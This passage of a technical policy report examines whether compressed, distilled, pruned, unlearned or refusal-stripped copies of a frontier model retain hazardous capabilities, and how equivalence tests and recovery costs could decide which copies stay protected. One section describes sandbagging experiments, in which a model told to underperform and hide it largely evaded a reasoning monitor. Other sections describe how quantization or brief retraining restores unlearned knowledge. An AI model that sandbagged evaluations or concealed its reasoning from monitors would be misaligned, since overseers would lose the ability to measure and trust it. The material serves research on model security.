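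A steady average also doesn't mean that the individual answers stay the same. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization flipped 5–13.6% of answers between right and wrong even when average accuracy fell by less than 2%. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If quantization makes 60 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the score falls to 790, but 110 answers have changed. This matters if a few of the questions test the knowledge needed for a weapon and the rest are easier.

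A 4-bit copy of a frontier model would probably keep nearly all of the original's hazardous knowledge, because general knowledge survives quantization well in every model family tested. It is harder to predict how well the copy would carry out a long cyberattack.

### Removing refusals and adding skills

A helpful-only version can score higher than the original on hazard evaluations because it never refuses. Suppose the original can correctly answer 70 of a test's 100 questions. If it refuses half the questions, including 35 that it could have answered, it scores 35. The helpful-only version scores 70 with the same capability. A hazard score from the public version can therefore understate the capability a thief would get.

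Multiple-choice tests can measure a model's knowledge separately from its willingness to help. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) used one to gauge hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With its refusals removed, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 65% on biology, down from 67%, while its measured willingness to help with dangerous biology requests rose from 75% to 92%. This fits the expectation that removing refusals leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, but a model this small can't show how much difference refusals make in a frontier model.

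Fine-tuning can also add a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained to count letters in words. It reached 97.6% accuracy, up from about 27% for the original model. A developer could therefore underestimate a version trained on, say, advanced virology by assuming that a derivative can do no more than the original.

### What a distilled student learns to match

Where ordinary training uses only the token that actually comes next, distillation teaches the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use this measure of the difference, in its simplest form:

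loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and Σ means adding up over all tokens. Suppose there are only three possible tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The student's loss is 0.89. The lowest possible loss is 0.80, which the student reaches by matching the teacher exactly. Training adjusts the student's weights to close this gap over billions or trillions of tokens.

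The second and third probabilities show the student which other tokens would also be plausible, and by how much.

### What the scaling law predicts

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and fitted a formula to the results:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses when predicting ordinary text, and lower is better. N_S is the number of weights in the student and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training.

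The formula predicts that a larger student, or one that trains on more tokens, gets closer to its teacher. The teacher's size matters only through the teacher's loss, so knowing that the hypothetical original has 50 times as many weights as its 20-billion-weight student is not enough to predict the gap between them.

Past a certain point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student because the teacher's predictions become too hard for the student to imitate. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

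Every part of the term added to L_T is positive, so the formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for its teacher. In the experiments, however, some students did better than their teachers, and some of those teachers were smaller than their students. A rule that assumes a student must be weaker than its teacher would miss these cases.

Distillation is also only a shortcut, because ordinary training with enough data or computation produced a model at least as good as the distilled student of the same size. It is most useful to someone who already has a strong teacher, as a frontier developer does. But the experiments measured how well models predicted general web text, and the hypothetical student is larger than any model tested, so the results don't show whether that student would keep the original's skill with weapons or cyberattacks.

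### Matching one skill and trailing broadly

Von Rad and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B with two students that Nvidia made by pruning the model to about half its size and then distilling the original into each pruned version. The student with half the layers scored 60.9% on a broad test of knowledge, almost the same as the teacher's 61.4%, but 30.0% on primary-school maths problems, against the teacher's 76.8%. The other student, which had as many layers as the teacher, but narrower ones, scored 51.6% on the maths problems and 58.0% on knowledge. Both students scored at most half as high as the teacher at following detailed instructions.

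A knowledge question may take one step to answer, while a maths problem takes several that depend on each other. As in the earlier calculation for quantization, a small loss at each step can add up to a large loss over a whole task. A test of facts about dangerous viruses could therefore make a student look much closer to its teacher than a test of planning an experiment would.

The training prompts also affect which capabilities survive distillation. A developer who uses only virology questions trains the student to match the teacher on virology, and the loss doesn't penalise it for being bad at law or programming. A small student may have enough capacity to match the teacher on virology, even if it could never do so on everything.

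Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* when they trained small Gemma models on a teacher model's answers. With enough varied data, the students improved on new questions from the collection they had trained on, but not on questions from two other collections. With the same amount of training on fewer examples, each repeated about twelve times, the students became worse than before training.

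The models in these experiments are much smaller than a frontier model, and the Llama students come from an older generation. The experiments show that a student can retain much more of some skills than others, but they don't measure how much a frontier developer's own students retain today.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that its training data never mentions. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

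1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues attributed this to shared starting weights. If the student begins with the same weights as the teacher, training it to imitate the teacher on any data tends to move its weights in a direction that also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a later finding by Schrodi and colleagues that most of the transfer depends on the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions.

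Skills can pass to a student in this way too. *Beyond Owls* used the letter-counting model as a teacher and had it answer ordinary instructions. A student built on the same base model was trained on 11,000 of these prompts and answers. It gained 16.8 percentage points at counting letters but remained far below the teacher's 97.6%. In a second setup, which trained only some of the weights in a new teacher and a new student, the student reached 59.8%. A student based on a different company's model gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for a comparable student whose teacher had no special training.

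Researchers disagree about whether the two models must share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer in either direction between Qwen and another public model, OLMo. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Its experiments used models that had not had chat training, which may explain some of the difference.

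The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained adapters of certain sizes, but not when they trained all the weights. In one case, training raised a student's rate of naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only with the opening instructions used in training. Without them, the rate was 12.9%.

So removing every dangerous question from the training data may not keep a dangerous skill out of a model distilled in-house, especially if the student starts from the teacher's own base model. The students in these experiments picked up animal preferences and letter counting, which doesn't show that weapons knowledge would transfer. The partial gains also suggest that much of a complex skill would be lost. Still, the results give developers a reason to test the student as well as inspect its data.

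### Pruning and early checkpoints

Pruning usually reduces capability more than quantization does for the same saving in space. Von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights from Llama 3.1 8B with each of two common methods, without retraining. Its score on the primary-school maths problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5% with one method and 36.9% with the other. Qwen 2.5 7B lost far less with the first method, falling from 86.7% to 75.8%. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, losses rose steeply once they removed more than about a fifth of the weights. A developer can't infer a pruned copy's capability from the share of weights removed, because it depends heavily on the model and the method.

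The evidence for early checkpoints is less direct. Busbridge and colleagues use a similar scaling formula for ordinary training, in which a model's loss falls as it sees more tokens. The data-dependent term is B / D^β, where D is the number of tokens. If β were 0.3, this term would be about twice as large after a tenth of the training as at the end. An early checkpoint should therefore be weaker than the finished model, but the formula describes average text prediction and can't be used to predict when a particular hazardous skill appears. An early checkpoint also lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, so an ordinary test may understate what it knows.

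### Retention by type of derivative

| Type | Size reduction | Capability kept | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy | 50% | About 97% or more of most average benchmark scores; 88% on reasoning in one comparison | Strong for knowledge, mixed for reasoning; no published hazard comparison |
| 4-bit copy | About 75% | About 97% or more on average across knowledge tests with good methods; from 81% to all of it on reasoning, depending on the model and method; less certain for agents | Strong for knowledge, mixed for reasoning and agents; no published hazard comparison |
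| 2.5- to 3-bit copy | 81–84% | From 24% of the original's software tasks to all of them, depending on the method | Weak: one model, and the best results come from the method's developer |
| 2-bit copy | About 88% | 75% of the original's software tasks with the same developer's method | Weak, for the same reason |
| Helpful-only version | None | Nearly all knowledge, with fewer refusals | Limited: small public models |
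| Copy with half its weights pruned | About 44% with a compact format | From 25% to 87% on primary-school maths | Moderate: two model families, no hazard tests |
| Student pruned from its teacher and then distilled | About 50% | 92–95% on knowledge, 47–61% on reasoning | Moderate: older, small models |
| Student with random starting weights | The developer chooses | Varies with the student's size, its data and the teacher | Good for predicting general text; no direct evidence on hazards |
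| Early checkpoint | None | Less than the finished model, by an unknown amount | Indirect: inferred from scaling laws |

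## Can equal scores on hazard evaluations decide?

The equal-capability test covers a derivative that does as well as the original on hazard evaluations and exempts one that doesn't, regardless of where its weights came from. The argument for it is that developers guard the original because of what someone could do with it, so the controls should depend on that ability. A student trained from random weights would be covered if it matched the original's skill with viruses. A copy that had lost that skill could move to an ordinary server, and people could work on it without special permission.

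### Two versions of the test

"As well as the original" can mean two things. Under the relative version, a derivative is covered if it scores within a set margin, such as 5 points, of the original. Under the threshold version, it is covered if it crosses the same hazard threshold as the original.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores that show how the two can disagree. The company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as cheaper members of Astra's family. It says they share Astra's types of data and training. That doesn't make them derivatives, but a developer might see similar scores from a derivative.

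| Biology test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

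On virology, Luna scores 6.7 points below Astra, so the relative version with a 5-point margin would not cover it. The threshold version would, because Luna's score of 49.1% is far above the 31% threshold. Near the threshold, the relative version can cover a copy that the threshold version does not. If the original scored 33% and a copy 30%, the copy would be within 5 points of the original but below the threshold.

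The threshold version seems closer to the purpose of the controls, but only if the threshold marks a real change in what people can do. On the virology test, OpenAI uses roughly the 80th-percentile score among 36 virologists, while Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the same group's average, 22.1%. A student model that scored 25% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

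Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on a single hazard test. OpenAI calls its thresholds indicative and treated Astra as High in biology after it crossed three of the four. Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and also considers the judgement of experts who try to plan an attack with the model's help.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

Suppose a developer gives the original and a derivative 200 questions each. The original gets 60% right and the derivative 56%. The standard error of the 4-point gap is:

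√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from about −4 to 12 points. It includes zero, so the developer can't show that the models differ, but it also includes 12, so the derivative might be far weaker than the original. "No significant difference" describes this result correctly, but it is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the two models are equal.

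An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), assumes that the models differ by at least the margin and asks whether the data can rule that out:

1. Test whether the original could be better by 5 points or more.
2. Test whether the derivative could be better by 5 points or more.
3. Declare the models equivalent only if both tests reject the gap, each at the 5% level.

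This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval to fall between −5 and +5. The interval in the example doesn't, so the developer has shown neither a difference nor equality within 5 points.

Inconclusive results like this are common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. At a margin of 2 points, 69% of the comparisons from an older set of models and 78% from a newer set showed neither equivalence nor a difference.

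A real difference can also be small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on the same kinds of puzzles in English and Korean. It found a statistically significant gap for four of 12 models, but for all 12, the scores in the two languages were equivalent within 10 points.

### How many questions a 5-point margin needs

The developer can work out in advance how many questions it needs. For an 80% chance of passing when the two models really are equal, the formula is:

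n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × V / m²

Here m is the margin and V measures how much the results vary. The 1.282 gives each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing. If each model answers its own set of questions and both score about 60%, V is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. With a margin of 0.05, n is about 1,650 questions per model. Singh's own formula would give about 1,190 because it uses 0.84 in place of 1.282, which gives each test a 20% chance of failing. Two equal models would then pass both tests only about 60% of the time.

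Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because most questions are easy or hard for both models and no longer add noise to the comparison. V becomes the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. The median share in Singh's collection was 12%, which lowers the requirement from 1,650 questions to about 410. If the derivative really is 2 points worse, it is closer to the limit for passing, and the requirement rises to about 820.

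Pairing narrows the interval in the 200-question example, but not enough to show that the scores are within 5 points of each other. If the models disagreed on 24 questions, with 16 in the original's favour and 8 in the derivative's, the interval would shrink to roughly 0 to 8 points.

Most hazard evaluations are smaller than this. The table uses the sizes of tests that OpenAI ran on Astra to estimate the smallest margin each could support, assuming scores near 60% and 12% disagreement. The figures for the smallest tests are very rough.

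| Test | Questions or tasks | Margin when comparing totals | Margin when pairing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into attacks) | 869 | 7 points | 3 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 11 | 6 |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | 262 | 13 | 6 |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws) | 183 | 15 | 7 |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 16 | 8 |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 20 | 10 |
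| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 26 | 13 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser component) | 41 | 32 | 16 |
| Sandbox Bench (breaking out of restricted software) | 22 | 43 | 22 |

Only ExploitGym could support a 5-point margin. These estimates are optimistic because they treat every question as independent. The 156 questions on unpublished protocols come from 52 protocols, three questions each, and SRE-Bench's 262 tasks come from 19 programs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, which means nine times as many questions would be needed for the same margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40–60% too small.

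The threshold version has the same problem. Luna's 38.6% on unpublished protocols is 2.2 points above the threshold, but with 156 independent questions its standard error would be about 3.9 points. The threshold is uncertain too, since it comes from 12 experts.

Evaluations that look more like real attacks tend to give even less precise comparisons. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Nobody could use ratings like these to establish that two models are equal within a narrow margin.

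### Who has to prove what

When results are this uncertain, the outcome often depends on the default. In the 200-question example, where the interval was −4 to 12 points, the derivative is exempt if the rule covers only derivatives that the developer has shown to be equal. With the same data, it stays under the controls if the rule covers every derivative that the developer hasn't shown to be weaker by more than 5 points.

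Under the first default, developers benefit from weak testing. A developer could run the 22-task Sandbox Bench, which would almost never establish equality within 5 points, and then release nearly every copy. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the equivalence test as shifting the burden of proof, because someone has to demonstrate equality. That burden is right when a company advertises a compressed model as being as good as the original, but wrong for security, where the company gains from a finding that the models differ.

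The second default reverses this. A small test leaves the interval wide, and the copy stays protected until the developer runs a better one. A copy that has clearly lost the ability can still be released from protected status. If the unlearned copy scored 30% on the 200 questions, the interval for the gap would run from about 22 to 38 points, well beyond the 5-point margin.

A one-sided test, which checks only whether the derivative is much worse than the original, also handles derivatives that do better. An ordinary equivalence test fails a copy that scores 10 points higher, because the two aren't equal. A helpful-only version, or one with extra training in virology, could then escape the controls because it is more capable than the original. The one-sided test is enough because security depends only on whether the derivative is much worse.

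### When a score hides a gap

A statistically sound comparison can still use a bad measurement. One common fault is saturation, where models score so close to the maximum that the test can't separate them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. A derivative that also scored 100% would look equal, however much ability it had lost above the level the test can measure. Astra solved only 10 of 22 tasks on Sandbox Bench, so that test could still show a difference. OpenAI has retired its two older cyber tests because they saturated.

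*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) applied an equivalence test with a 5-point margin to eight frontier models that had reached the top of a benchmark. A pass in such a case may reflect the benchmark's limits as much as the models' similarity.

Memorised answers can also raise a score. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and got in through that one instead. OpenAI says its results on this test may be inflated for such reasons. A derivative could lose some of this memory and look less skilled, or keep it and look more skilled than it would be against a new target.

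A compressed model can get exactly the same score as the original while getting different questions right. This happened in 128 of the 145 comparisons where Singh found equal scores.

### When a model scores below its ability

Testers can correct for refusals in several ways. On OpenAI's 60 questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%. Counting its 16 refusals and partial answers as correct raises the score to 90%. Leaving those 16 questions out gives 38 of 44, or 86%. Such adjustments can reverse a comparison between models. Luna's 69.2% is above Astra's raw score but well below both adjusted scores.

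Testing a helpful-only version avoids some of these adjustments but may still understate what the model can do. Anthropic ran several biology tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which still refused occasionally. The company suspects that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in that snapshot. OpenAI's helpful-only version of Astra did slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting how mutations change a protein (0.35 versus 0.40) and slightly better at predicting which coronaviruses enter cells (0.45 versus 0.42).

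Testers also have to use the same tools and scoring. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version of Anthropic's virology test, but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the updated one. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, but they might count under a rule with a narrow margin. The scoring program alone can change a score more than compression does. When Singh changed the program that extracts a model's final answer from its text, measured accuracy on a maths test rose from 23% to 57%, although the model's output was the same.

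The amount of computing available during the test also matters. OpenAI's experts let Astra work on a widely used browser with up to 64 helper agents. Astra's first working attack took 29 hours, so it would have failed a test limited to 24 hours. Adapting that attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

Comparing a compressed copy with the original over the same number of attempts may be misleading, because the copy is cheaper to run. Suppose the original succeeds in 50% of attempts and a 4-bit copy succeeds in 40% at half the cost. An attacker can then make two attempts with the copy for the price of one with the original. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, compared with 50% for the single attempt with the original. thezvi raises this point in *Claude Opus 5*, a blog review of Opus 5's system card. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the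 same threshold verdicts as Mythos because the two were about equally capable. thezvi accepts this if Anthropic has confirmed that Opus 5's higher speed and half price don't change the verdicts.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The weights hadn't changed, but a relative test with a 5-point margin would have classed it as a weaker model. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the sandbagged questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly. Because Astra was told to underperform, the experiment isn't evidence that it does so unprompted.

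*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested how well people can detect deliberate underperformance. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models by questioning all five, examining their internal activity, or training them further, but couldn't do so reliably. Brief training did reliably recover the hidden ability, even with a single correct demonstration of the task, while better prompts did not.

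A developer could therefore give both the original and the derivative a little training on each task before comparing them. This would also help when an honest model does badly only because the prompts are weak. But in the auditing game, the training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training may mean either that the derivative had been hiding an ability or that it has just learned one. The more training the developer allows, the closer the comparison gets to testing how much training it takes to restore a lost ability.

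### Choosing the answer in advance

Even an honest developer has to choose a margin, a benchmark and a date, and each can decide the result.

A slightly wider margin can turn a failure into a pass. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared models on 635 paired items and established equivalence with Claude Opus 4.6 at a margin of 7 points, but not at 5. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at the strictest margin and all ten at the next one. Ideally, the margin would be the smallest drop in score that makes a real attack noticeably harder. There is no established way to convert points on a virology test into the difficulty of an attack, so a developer can easily argue for the margin it prefers.

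The choice of benchmark matters just as much. On the raw scores in the first table, GPT-6 Sol is 5.2 points behind Astra on virology, 3.1 behind on unpublished protocols and 3 ahead on published ones. With a 5-point margin, a developer that wanted looser controls could pick virology, the only one of the three where Sol falls further behind than the margin allows. Results also don't always carry over from one test to another. OpenAI didn't test Luna for Critical biology skills because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests in the first table, which seems reasonable for a weaker model. But on a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, Astra itself scored 0%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6%.

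The date of the comparison can matter because the original keeps changing. If a 4-bit copy matches the original in March, further training may have raised the original's score by 10 points by September. A developer who compares the copy with the September version will no longer count it as equal, although it is as dangerous as it was in March. A developer can also test a copy before good prompts and tools exist for it, and keep relying on that result once they do.

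The developer should fix these choices in writing before anyone makes the copy. In Singh's audit of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none had stated a numerical margin in advance. For hazard evaluations, the written plan would also have to set the tools, time limit, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a useful check by first comparing two samples from the same model. If those samples don't match, the test is too noisy to judge a derivative. The developer should also schedule new tests, since a result from old tools can become outdated even if the file hasn't changed.

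### Which of the eight copies the test covers

The table assumes that the original is far above the hazard threshold and that testers account for refusals. "Relative" covers a derivative unless the developer has shown that it is more than 5 points weaker than the original.

| Copy | Relative | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Renamed twin | Yes | Yes |
| 2. 4-bit copy | Probably | Yes |
| 3. Helpful-only version | Yes | Yes |
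| 4. Unlearned copy | No | No, if its score falls far enough |
| 5. Bare adapter | Can't be scored | Can't be scored |
| 6. In-house student | Depends on its score | Depends on its score |
| 7. Outsiders' student | Depends on its score | Depends on its score |
| 8. Early checkpoint | No | No, if it is early enough |

A test based on equal hazard scores covers a model's safeguarded twin only if testers bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, so a hazard test run through the public product would make it look much weaker than Mythos 5.

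The adapter has no score of its own. The developer could compare the original model's scores with and without the adapter and attribute any gain to it, but a gain of zero wouldn't show that its theft would be harmless. The adapter might only remove refusals, which matters a great deal to a thief who already has the original model.

The test exempts the unlearned copy because its current score is low, even if someone could easily restore the removed knowledge. It exempts the checkpoint for the same reason, but the checkpoint's status changes as training continues. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training. A developer that saves the weights every few hours could hardly run a 29-hour browser exercise on each snapshot, so it would have to pick a point at which coverage begins and leave a safety margin before it.

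A test based on equal scores could also cover models that aren't derived from the protected one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured OpenAI's Astra at 57.8% on the virology test after excluding refusals. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. The test was run differently for each model, so the close match may be partly luck, but by these scores Anthropic's model would count as equal to Astra. OpenAI can't limit who reads a file on Anthropic's servers, so a rule based on capability also has to specify whose files it applies to.

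## Can the cost of recovering lost capability decide?

An unlearned copy can fail every hazard evaluation and still need only a few hours of retraining to pass them. The recovery-cost test would cover such a copy because a thief could restore it quickly.

### Why the test needs a ratio

The simplest test, which would cover any copy that someone could restore for less than a fixed price, has several problems. A price of $1 million, for example, is out of reach for most individuals but trivial for a state, and computing gets cheaper every year. A fixed price also ignores the thief's other options. Guarding a copy that costs $40,000 to restore prevents very little if anyone can get the same capability from a public model for $50,000, but if the only alternative costs $500 million, even a copy that costs $5 million to restore may be well worth guarding.

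A ratio takes the alternative into account:

recovery ratio = (cost of bringing the derivative to the original's hazard score) / (cost of bringing the best open-weight model to the same score)

The rule covers a derivative when the ratio is below a set bound. With a bound of 0.1, it covers any copy that would save a thief more than 90% of the cost. The "best" public model is the cheapest to bring up to the score, which may not be the one that scores highest today.

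A copy that already matches the original's score costs nothing to restore, so its ratio is 0. Once a public model also reaches that score, both costs are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the rule must state separately that coverage ends there.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the "excludability ratio", for a system that spreads a model across many participants' computers. The ratio compares the computation needed to rebuild the model from mismatched pieces with the computation needed to train it from scratch. In a test on a Llama model with a billion weights, rebuilding took about 60% as much computation as training from scratch. Training from scratch is the wrong comparison for a frontier model, because a thief could start from a strong public model instead.

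The ratio does not reflect how much money an attacker would save by stealing the copy. If restoring a copy costs $5 and improving a public model costs $100, the ratio is 0.05 and the rule covers the copy, although stealing it saves only $95. If the costs are $200 million and $1 billion, the ratio is 0.2 and the rule leaves out a copy that would save an attacker $800 million.

### How coverage can lapse

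Suppose restoring the unlearned copy takes 10²⁰ operations, and bringing the best public model to the same score takes 10²³. Then someone publishes a better model that can be brought to that score with only 2 × 10²⁰.

| | Unlearned copy | Best public model | Ratio | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 10²⁰ | 10²³ | 0.001 | Yes |
| After the release | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 0.5 | No |

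At the earlier price of $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, restoring the copy costs about $140 both before and after, while the cost of the public route falls from about $139,000 to $280. The copy is just as easy to restore, but coverage lapses because stealing it no longer saves much.

Like the EU code's exemption for models inferior to public ones, this rule can stop covering a file that hasn't changed. But it compares the cost of improving the copy with the cost of improving a public model, so a weak copy that someone could quickly improve stays covered.

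### Hazardous knowledge after unlearning

Researchers usually test unlearning with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. They make the model unlearn the hazardous material, retrain it on some related text and see how much of its score returns.

Lost capability often returns quickly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that a standard unlearning method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on biology questions to 26%, about the level of random guessing. After retraining on 60 samples, the model scored 63%. With a new unlearning method, the score after the same retraining was 36%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each unlearned with a different method, regained an average of 27 and 30 percentage points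 across biology and cybersecurity.

Some of the other models in that comparison regained little, but only because unlearning had also ruined their other abilities. A developer who saw only the hazard scores could mistake a broken model for a safe one. Comparisons between two working models can also mislead, because a model that starts with a lower score has more to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) deals with this by comparing versions that had forgotten equally well before retraining. Its new method reduced recovery but didn't prevent it.

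A higher score doesn't always mean the model has regained the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Retraining could teach a model tricks like this, so the paper also uses a version of the test that doesn't show the model the other options.

### Quantization can undo unlearning

Recovery may not require any training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove knowledge of news articles and the Harry Potter novels from models with about 7 billion weights, then rounded the weights to 4 bits. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after it.

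One example shows the size of the effect. The scores measure how closely a model reproduces the novels' text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Same model after unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

The unlearned model looks like one that has never seen the books when it runs at full precision, but quantizing it to 4 bits brings it close to the model that learned them.

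4-bit quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging other skills. For example, a weight might be 0.41 in the original and 0.43 after unlearning. If 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, both weights round to 0.4, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the values might be 0.00625 apart, so the weights round to 0.4125 and 0.43125, and the change survives.

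A research team could accidentally restore hazardous knowledge by compressing an unlearned copy to save memory. A thief who takes only 4 bits of each weight, to get around a limit on outbound data, might also receive a smaller file that contains more hazardous knowledge than the one the developer tested.

Unlearning done with newer methods can survive quantization. After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), quantizing a model to 4 bits raised its score for reproducing news text by only 4.7 points, to 5.8, and hardly changed its score for the novels. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports models that stay close to their full-precision behaviour at 4 bits. Both results concern the kind of news and book text that Zhang and colleagues used, so they are weak evidence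 about weapons knowledge.

### Models that never learned the hazardous material

A developer can also remove hazardous documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without this filtering. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the main training data by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words.

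They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 24,453 specialist documents. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens.

That is still only 0.055% of the tokens in the original training, and the researchers call it "not a very large amount". Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour.

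Filtering also held up better than unlearning-style safeguards when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models didn't improve on the hazardous questions, while models with safeguards added after training quickly regained the knowledge they had lost. A team that fine-tunes an unlearned copy for harmless office work might therefore restore what the developer had removed.

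But the filtered models could use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt. None of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplying the relevant text, so measuring retraining alone can miss an easier way to recover the capability.

The models were small and deliberately undertrained, and later work is mixed on how far the result extends. *DETER* (2026), which measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one, cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering individual tokens works better as models get larger. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out hazardous data. Even when Evo 2 was not fine-tuned, a simple predictor using its internal activity could estimate how dangerous a virus was about as well as it could with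 an unfiltered model.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. The experimenters took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote some of its weights without changing its outputs, much as one can reorder a model's neurons. This took one pass over the weights and no training. The unfiltered model then relearned more slowly than the filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. The result covers only those runs and that budget, but it shows that slow relearning doesn't prove the knowledge is missing. An attacker who knew about the rewriting could perhaps reverse it before retraining the model.

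### Two models with the same answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide some of the best evidence that scores alone aren't enough. They used Korean as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill:

1. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone.
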